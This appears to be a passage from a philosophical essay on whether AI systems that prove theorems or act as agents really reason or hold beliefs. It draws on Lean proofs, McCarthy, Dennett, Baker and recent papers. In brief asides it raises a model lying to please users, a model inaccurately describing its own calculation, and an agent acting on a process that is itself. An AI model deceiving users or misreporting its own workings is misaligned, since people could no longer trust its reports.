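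Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one we meant. For example, whole numbers in Lean start at 0, and its standard library gives 0 no proper divisors, so the sum of its proper divisors is 0. If someone defined a perfect number as one that equals the sum of its proper divisors, without requiring it to be positive, Lean would accept a valid proof that the smallest perfect number is 0. Writing about an earlier set of OpenAI's results, SiliconANGLE (2026) said that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed the automatically translated statements before the models received them. Four days after the release of the October manuscripts, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for those results.

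Even a correct Lean proof of the right statement may not be the proof in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the Lean version with the written one and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader of the paper is studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

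### New, correct and understood

A result can be correct without being new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Bloom had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

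Novelty is also a matter of degree. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used an approach that the mathematicians Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of progress he and Levent Alpöge had made and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known technique, which everyone had missed, may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Such a solution wouldn't show a lack of reasoning, because much of what mathematicians do is see that an old technique applies to a new problem.

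A proof can be new and correct even if hardly anyone understands it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Bloom had more success with Problem 1, which asks how small the largest of $n$ numbers can be if no two selections from them have the same sum. The obvious example is 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra disproved this using matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

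This shows that *he* came to understand something the original proof hadn't made clear. It doesn't show that the model lacked understanding, since people also publish clumsy proofs of things they understand well. We could find out more by asking the model which assumptions each step needs, or whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

### Peirce's two weaknesses

Peirce said that machines lack initiative and can do only what their builders designed them to do. Both complaints apply to the GIMPS computers, because people choose the numbers to test and the test works only for numbers of one form.

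Astra chose its own procedures. In four successful attempts at Problem 126, it found three different arguments, which led to results of different strengths. Peirce couldn't imagine a machine finding its way through a long proof, as Astra did.

The model didn't choose its own problems, though, and Adamczewski and Bloom emphasize that their test measures only problem-solving. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work discovering the right *lemmas*, the smaller results on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving them. But Litt's point also counts in the model's favour, because proving a hard theorem requires finding lemmas too. One example is the bound in the second step of the Erdős–Sós proof, which nobody had asked for.

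The model behind the October manuscripts may also have come up with some of the questions it answered. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect it did, because some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, Peirce's first complaint mostly doesn't apply to this model. But a student who solves a problem her teacher set has still reasoned, so who thought of the questions matters more for how much credit the model deserves than for whether it reasoned.

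Peirce's second complaint applies even less well to Astra. The programmers at GIMPS didn't know which numbers would turn out to be prime, but they knew exactly how the computers would find out. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, so nobody could have designed Astra to follow known steps to a proof. Astra's many failures show that its abilities are limited, but they don't show that its builders fixed in advance what it could do.

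### Guided search or mathematical reasoning?

On one reading, these systems search. The model has learned from a great deal of mathematics which steps tend to follow which. It proposes many steps, and a checker such as Lean rejects the invalid ones until a proof passes. The Navier–Stokes result fits this reading fairly well, since Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents working on it.

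The search can't be blind, because there are far too many possible texts to try, just as there were too many possible conversations to list in Block's table. Success must therefore depend almost entirely on proposing good steps, which leaves the question of what guides the proposals.

On the other reading, the model reasons, in that it takes a step because the earlier ones support it and gives up an approach because it has found out why the approach fails. This doesn't exclude searching. Mathematicians, guided by experience, also try many ideas that fail, and referees check their work. The two readings differ on whether the model itself can tell a good step from a bad one or depends on the checker to do so.

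More than half of the October results have no Lean proof, so if nearly all of these turn out to be correct, something other than Lean separated the good proofs from the bad. That might have been OpenAI's staff or another model, rather than the model that wrote the proofs, since only about one problem in eleven led to a published result. To find out, we would need to know how often the model claimed to have a proof and was wrong, which is a good reason, besides Sutherland's, to publish the failures.

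The records of single attempts could be even more informative. When Lean rejects a proof, a model that is only searching might vary the text until something passes, whereas one that is reasoning should more often return to the step that caused the error, even when Lean reports it somewhere else. Researchers could also insert a false lemma into a half-finished proof, with Lean switched off, and check whether the model detects it before building on it. Another test would be to change the theorem slightly, as in the tests with altered problems. If asked to prove that *six* lines are enough in the example above, a model that has followed its own argument should respond that the two totals can now both be 1,440, so there is no contradiction.

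Nobody seems to have published such a study of these proofs. For now, the Erdős–Sós proof is somewhat easier to explain if the model was reasoning. Lean only checks the steps of a proof, so the idea of counting orderings had to come from elsewhere, and the model had to treat it as promising before there was a complete proof to check. A defender of the search reading could say the idea was just one of many that training had made likely. That may be true, but mathematicians often can't say where their ideas come from either, and we judge their reasoning mostly by what they do with those ideas.

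## When it is right to credit a machine with beliefs and intentions

Saying that Astra treated one idea as promising and gave up on another credits it with something like beliefs and aims. People talk about machines this way all the time, often without meaning it literally. Some writers think such talk is justified whenever it helps us explain what a machine does. Others think the machine must also have something more, such as a sense of itself or the right kind of internal states.

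### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", stated the first view boldly. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote, "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs." Searle once asked him which beliefs his thermostat had. By Searle's account, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, too cold, and just right.

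McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can have beliefs is more modest than it sounds, although Searle cited it as an example of exaggeration. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time rather than treat them as a single concept of mind, so a thermostat could have beliefs about the temperature without having beliefs about its beliefs, or feelings of any kind.

McCarthy set two standards for ascribing beliefs to machines. An ascription is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is easy but tells us little, because we already know how a thermostat works. He thought ascriptions were most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

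Crediting a program with beliefs and goals can help even someone who has its complete code. She may be unable to observe the program's current state, and simulating the program may take too long. A statement about its goals may cover more cases than she could simulate. If the program has a fault, she may find it faster by asking what the program falsely believes than by reading every line.

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy of the same kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) classes Dennett as an *interpretationist*, someone who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and the behaviour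 is complex enough. Interpretationists don't require anything further to be going on inside the system.

### What the stance adds

If we say that the search program wants to find a perfect number and believes it can do so by trying each number in turn, we'll correctly predict that it prints 6. But anyone who reads its four lines of code can predict that too, along with the nine divisions it performs. This kind of description can also mislead us. If a programmer changes `!= n` to `!= n + 1`, the program looks for a kind of number that nobody has ever found. A person who wanted such a number would eventually suspect that none exists and try to prove it, but the program keeps dividing.

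Crediting a machine with a goal is useful when the machine plans, because the goal helps us predict how it will respond to many different obstacles. Suppose someone asks the stepwise model for the sum of the proper divisors of 8,127, and the tool that runs its code is broken. If we treat the model as wanting the sum, we'll expect it to do the divisions in writing or look for another tool. Nobody could work this out by reading billions of weights, and running a copy of the model would show us only what happens in one case.

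One objection is that a description can be useful without being true. It's useful to say that water seeks its own level, but water isn't seeking anything. Block's Aunt Bubbles machine is a harder case. We could predict its conversation very well by treating it as a chatty woman with a nephew who is a professor, but it only looks up stored replies.

Dennett answered the general objection in "Real Patterns" (1991). Roughly, he held that a pattern really exists in a set of data if using it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every item would, even if the description gets some items wrong. For example, we might have a record of everything a coding agent did in a thousand sessions. If the short description "it was trying to make the tests pass" lets us reconstruct much of that record, it describes a pattern that was there whether or not anyone noticed it.

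This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs and desires exist only in the observer's interpretation. It doesn't help much with Aunt Bubbles, because her conversation has a real pattern too. Block would say that the pattern comes from the programmers who thought of her replies.

McCarthy's account of deliberate action demands more than usefulness, and it may help here. He says an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this test, we need a theory in which we can change the intentions and leave everything else the same. He gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. Because they share a theory of skiing, they can settle whether the pupil would have stayed up with his knees bent without imagining a whole alternative world.

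The thermostat passes this test in a small way. When the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20, the heating is on. If the dial were at 16 instead, the heating would be off. The dial setting plays the part of a desire and the temperature reading that of a belief, and we can change either one separately. The Aunt Bubbles machine has no such parts. To give the machine a different aim, someone would have to rewrite its replies row by row.

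Researchers have changed something like a belief inside a language model. When they replaced its internal representation of "spider" with "ant", its answer for the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Finding and changing something that sets a model's goal, as the dial on a thermostat sets the target temperature, would be better evidence of intentions than any number of successful predictions of its behavior.

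### Could a computer think of itself as "I"?

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thought that computers couldn't act at all. Her argument, in *Why Computers Can't Act* (Baker, 1981), is short:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines don't have one.
4. So machines aren't agents.

The second premise relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it." Baker argues that no name or description can replace the "I". She imagines J. Johnson, a millionaire who loses his memory. He wins the lottery at about the time he reads that the missing J. Johnson's fortune is gone. He now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't.

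When a computer prints "I am in state S", the "I" refers to the computer, but this doesn't show that the computer is self-conscious. The "me" on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me" refers to the bottle's contents in the same way, and nobody thinks poison is self-conscious. Baker concedes, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, but she denies that they can think of any thoughts as their own.

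Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. The program would need rules for getting from facts about a certain thing to the thought "that's me", and even people have no such rules. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. When people do make such discoveries, she says, they rely on first-person beliefs they already have.

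That last point seems right, but it shows less than she needs. If every inference to a first-person belief starts from another first-person belief, then nobody inferred their first one. People must have acquired theirs in some other way as they grew up, and the argument doesn't show that design or training couldn't also produce one in a machine.

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) strengthens Baker's argument before criticizing it. Baker claims in her title that computers *can't* act, so she must show that they couldn't have a first-person perspective, not just that they lack one. Berkich also limits her conclusion to *original* agency. A Mars rover does things, but a sceptic can say that it only extends its builders' agency, much as its symbols have only derived intentionality.

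Berkich then attacks the second premise with an account of intention from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this account, someone climbs a tree with the intention of escaping a tiger if three things are true:

- She is in favour of escaping the tiger.
- She believes that by climbing the tree she will escape it.
- These attitudes cause her to climb, and cause it in the right way.

The last clause is there for cases like Smith's. He boards a plane marked "London" to fly to England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's belief and desire made him board, and he arrives where he wanted to go, but only by luck.

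Davidson does not mention "I" in his account. Baker could point out that the climber's belief is about *herself*. Berkich replies that a creature can represent itself without having a concept of itself. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before he moved would probably be too slow to escape.

The difference matters for software too. An agent might read in a log that process 4127 is filling up the disk and try to shut it down, without registering that the agent itself is that process. If it found this out and stopped writing files instead, it would have made a discovery rather like the one J. Johnson still has to make. That needn't involve self-consciousness, but it's hard to see what more the agent would need to act on what it had found.

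Baker's views later moved in this direction. Berkich reports that her later work credited infants and animals with a *rudimentary* first-person perspective and a minimal kind of agency. A dog that digs up a bone it buried, for example, is at the centre of its own world without needing to understand itself. She reserved the *robust* perspective for persons. She also came to think that being an artefact doesn't make a thing inferior in its basic nature.

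Her 1981 argument is therefore best read as a claim about the self-conscious agency of persons, and it gives little reason to deny minimal agency to a machine that plans. But the dog has one advantage over the planning machine, since it wants the bone without being told to.

### Does ChatGPT have a mind?

Goldstein and Levinstein collect what existing theories require for beliefs, desires and intentions, and check whether language models meet those requirements. They distinguish representations, which are internal states that can be true or false of the world, from dispositions to act. Most of their evidence is about representations.

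Their main example is a small model called Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. A probe could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers altered the activity that represented a square. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. They also trained a version only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves, and it did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

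Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and conclude that language models meet all of them.

| What a representation must do | Some of the evidence | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board | The model may not use what a probe finds |
| Affect behaviour | Altering the board changes the moves | Researchers have tested this for only some kinds of information |
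| Take part in something like ordinary reasoning | A small network learned a general method for adding on a clock face | Some models that know A is B can't say that B is A |
| Mirror the structure of what it represents | GPT-3 could extend number codes for reds to blues | Different things can have the same structure |
| Come from a process of selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce error | Training selects for predicting text |

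Goldstein and Levinstein have a reasonable reply to the last weakness. Representing the world can be a good way to predict text about it, so training may select for both. The third condition is the least secure. Other researchers have argued that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this would make its behaviour look less psychological.

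The examples also come from several different models, some of them tiny, so they are better evidence that language models *can* meet each condition than that any one model meets all five. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them a little, though Goldstein and Levinstein think language models do much better.

Belief requires more than representations, because belief and desire work together. As the philosopher Robert Stalnaker put it, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. A machine could have an accurate internal map of the world and still behave too haphazardly to want anything.

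A pure language model only produces text, which raises doubt about whether it can act at all. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that people do a great deal by writing, and that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments in which models played economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer when it had already played the responder. Coding agents are better evidence, because they break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails.

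Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications:

- *Users set the goals.* An agent's apparent desires may depend entirely on its instructions.
- *Sessions don't last.* An agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones doesn't build up a stable set of beliefs.
- *The dispositions may be shallow.* Pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all push the agent's behaviour in different directions, and there may be no single set of goals behind them.

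The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an accountant also gets her tasks from other people and still intends to balance the books. It does bear on whether the agent wants anything for its own sake. The second doesn't rule out beliefs that last as long as a session, since the man with amnesia could believe for a minute that 496 is a perfect number. The third is more serious and is close to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the greatest threat. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, it's hard to find any one goal that its actions promote.

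A model's inconsistent answers could be explained in two ways. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers are lies. The second explanation is risky because almost any output could please somebody, so anyone who defends it should say in advance what a model with that goal would not do.

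Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you can give it up in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could meet this condition even though its weights don't change while people use it, because its internal activity changes as it reads new text. They distinguish *occurrent* beliefs, which are active now, from *dispositional* ones, which we have even when we aren't thinking about them. On Helton's view, a model might have only occurrent beliefs. Their reply also answers Gottlieb and colleagues, who assumed that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights.

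They conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are robust enough. They expect the matter to be easier to settle for anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states, because researchers can inspect a model far more thoroughly than a brain.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much stronger conclusion. They hold that sophisticated language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions, and they don't think we should begin with theories of mind or with the details of the computation. They begin with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. From there, they argue by what they call *Holistic Network Assumptions*, which link one mental ability to others:

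1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Answering a question implies knowing something.
3. Knowing something implies believing it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever use a similar chain of inferences to get from action to intention. When critics point out a model's mistakes, they reply that humans make mistakes too. They also reject what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, as when someone says that a model is *just* predicting words and takes that to settle the matter. When critics say that a model lacks something necessary, such as a body, they argue either that the model has it or that it isn't necessary. They leave consciousness out of their argument.

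Freire and colleagues are more cautious. They worry that when we describe machines in ordinary words, we take for granted what is in dispute. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" makes ChatGPT look like a speaker who means something. They also discuss the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to see more understanding in a program than its workings justify. Cappelen and Dever think that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a model that stays accurate may only strengthen the illusion.

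The argument's weak point seems to be the word "answers", which has the same problem as "calculates" in Hauser's argument about his pocket calculator. In a thin sense, the table answers questions too, since it pairs each question with a reply, but answering in that sense doesn't imply knowledge. In a richer sense, only someone who knows something, or at least thinks she does, can answer a question. But a sceptic has no reason to accept the argument's first step if "answers" is meant in that sense. Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point against the charge that it is only metaphor or loose talk. But to show that a language model answers in a richer sense than the table, we'd have to compare how the two work, and Cappelen and Dever don't want to begin there.

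They are right that the critics often ask too much. Freire and colleagues' point about long conversations shows that models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they have no beliefs. People also lose track in long conversations.

### Two ways to explain the appearances away

Many critics accept that language models seem to have beliefs but argue that this is misleading. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common strategies for arguing this.

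The *robustness* strategy uses failures as evidence. If a pupil gets full marks on her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly different version, we should be less confident that it has the ability it seemed to have.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such a failure can be good evidence, but argue that it may have another explanation. Models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", probably due more to the way they receive the word, in a few large pieces instead of single letters, than to poor reasoning.

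People also have predictable lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although it was Noah's ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs surgery, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models went on giving this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, so the riddle alone can't show that models can't, although it does show that they weren't reasoning well from the changed text.

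Deciding what counts as having the ability is also difficult. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of belief, a machine without it has no beliefs. But if belief only requires making simple assertions or choosing actions to suit the circumstances, a chess computer may have them. We can't choose between these definitions by running experiments on robustness.

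The *etiological* strategy appeals to how a model came to behave as it does. In one form, a critic says that training on human text fully explains a model's words, so we don't need beliefs to explain them. Grzankowski and colleagues say this works only if the critic's explanation both competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is better than it.

A physical explanation and a psychological one can often both be right. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing her nerve cells or by saying that she was thirsty. Similarly, predicting the next word can require reasoning. To predict well, a model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has to solve a logical problem.

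The critic's explanation may not be better. "It was trained to predict text" fits the answer 6 and the answer 8 equally well, so it doesn't help us predict which one the model will give. If we instead credit the model with a general ability to work out what other people believe, we can predict that it will do well on new tests of that ability. The explanation in terms of beliefs is more informative only because it makes predictions that robustness experiments can prove wrong.

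In another form of the strategy, the critic says that a model's history *rules out* the mental state. The critic might argue, for example, that a model can't understand language because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might still learn to represent what people intend, especially when its later training rewards answers that people prefer. The critic would have to show that it doesn't, or that understanding requires a particular history, and neither is easy.

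Debunking sometimes succeeds, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried a 1 when it added 36 and 59. It was convincing in that case because it relied on direct evidence about the calculation, which a general remark about predicting words can't provide.

### What people's impressions are worth

Many users speak of language models as if they had thoughts and wishes, and so do scientists, who ask whether a model "knows what it knows". If the debunking arguments fail, people may be tempted to treat this way of speaking as evidence that the models have minds.

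But people attribute minds very easily. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched an animation of moving geometric shapes and saw a story about pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. One proposed explanation is that natural selection made us too quick to detect agents, since missing a predator is much more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one.

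People's backgrounds affect what they attribute to robots. In a study by Spatola and colleagues, participants saw examples of people interacting with robots and judged how plausible it was to describe each scene in mental, human or spiritual terms. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs (roughly, that natural things have souls or spirits) attributed more thinking to the robots, but not more emotion. Among Western participants, stronger animistic beliefs went with attributing more emotion, but not more thinking. Because these differences were between participants rather than robots, such attributions are partly evidence about the observer.

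How much an impression tells us depends on how likely people would be to have it if it were false. Suppose that 90% of users would credit a chatbot with beliefs if it had them, and 80% would do so if it didn't. These figures are only an illustration. Someone who began with even odds, and then learned that a randomly chosen user had credited the chatbot with beliefs, should raise her estimate to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.53,$$

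which is hardly a change. The opinions of a thousand more users wouldn't help much if they were all responding to the same fluent style.

Signs of a mind are especially weak evidence when they come from a language model. Language models learn from text by people who have beliefs and feelings, so they will produce these signs whether or not they have a mind. Companies may strengthen the impression by giving a product a name, a voice and emotional language. Interrogators sometimes took even ELIZA, a much simpler program, for a person.

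Grzankowski and colleagues think that if people readily apply the word "belief" to language models, this is evidence of what people mean by the word, and a theory on which they are all wrong should explain the mistake. Similarly, our ordinary idea of a plant helps scientists decide which group of organisms to call plants, even though they may have to tell us that kelp isn't one. It is sensible to use ordinary opinion this way, as long as it guides only the choice of definition. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular machine fits the definition.

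### What would follow if a machine reasons

Grzankowski and colleagues recommend a *modest inflationism*, which treats some mental states as less demanding than others. On one well-known theory, a belief is just an internal state that has content and plays the usual role in producing behaviour. If a language model has such states, they think we may say it has beliefs, provided we make clear that we are using the word in this lean sense. They argue that the lean state is still a mental state, even if human belief involves more. They are much more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation, creativity and moral agency, which seem to need a more integrated mind.

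It would be natural to credit a reasoning machine with beliefs in the lean sense if it relied on its conclusions in later steps and in its actions. But reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because a machine might only draw consequences from suppositions. Rational deliberation is also on the demanding list, so if reasoning means careful deliberation about what to think, having beliefs in the lean sense falls far short of being a reasoner.

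Freire and colleagues suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people set its objectives and limits. Calling it this recognizes that it acts on its own to some extent, without implying that it has humanlike intentions or bears moral responsibility. In later work, Baker similarly distinguishes minimal, rational and moral agency. A child can reason before being old enough to blame, so even if a machine works out how to do something harmful, we can't infer that it is to blame instead of the people who built it or gave it the task.

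*Consciousness.* Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, from *experience*, which includes pain and pleasure. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The debunking arguments are also strongest against claims that machines have experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on people's descriptions of their experiences may completely explain why a model describes experiences of its own, in a way that competes with the idea that it really has them. Berkich, who defends the possibility of machine intentions, thinks it would be foolish at this point for anyone to claim that a robot they have built has experiences.

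*Moral status.* Goldstein and Levinstein mention a theory of well-being on which a person's good consists in getting what she desires, so anything with desires might be open to harm. They add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. If desires are enough, the coding agent is a stronger candidate for moral status than the proof program, because it at least behaves as if it wants something. If consciousness is also necessary, neither making plans nor proving many theorems correctly would show that a machine can be harmed. Moral status doesn't require reasoning, since it is wrong to hurt a newborn baby even though she can't work out that 6 is a perfect number.
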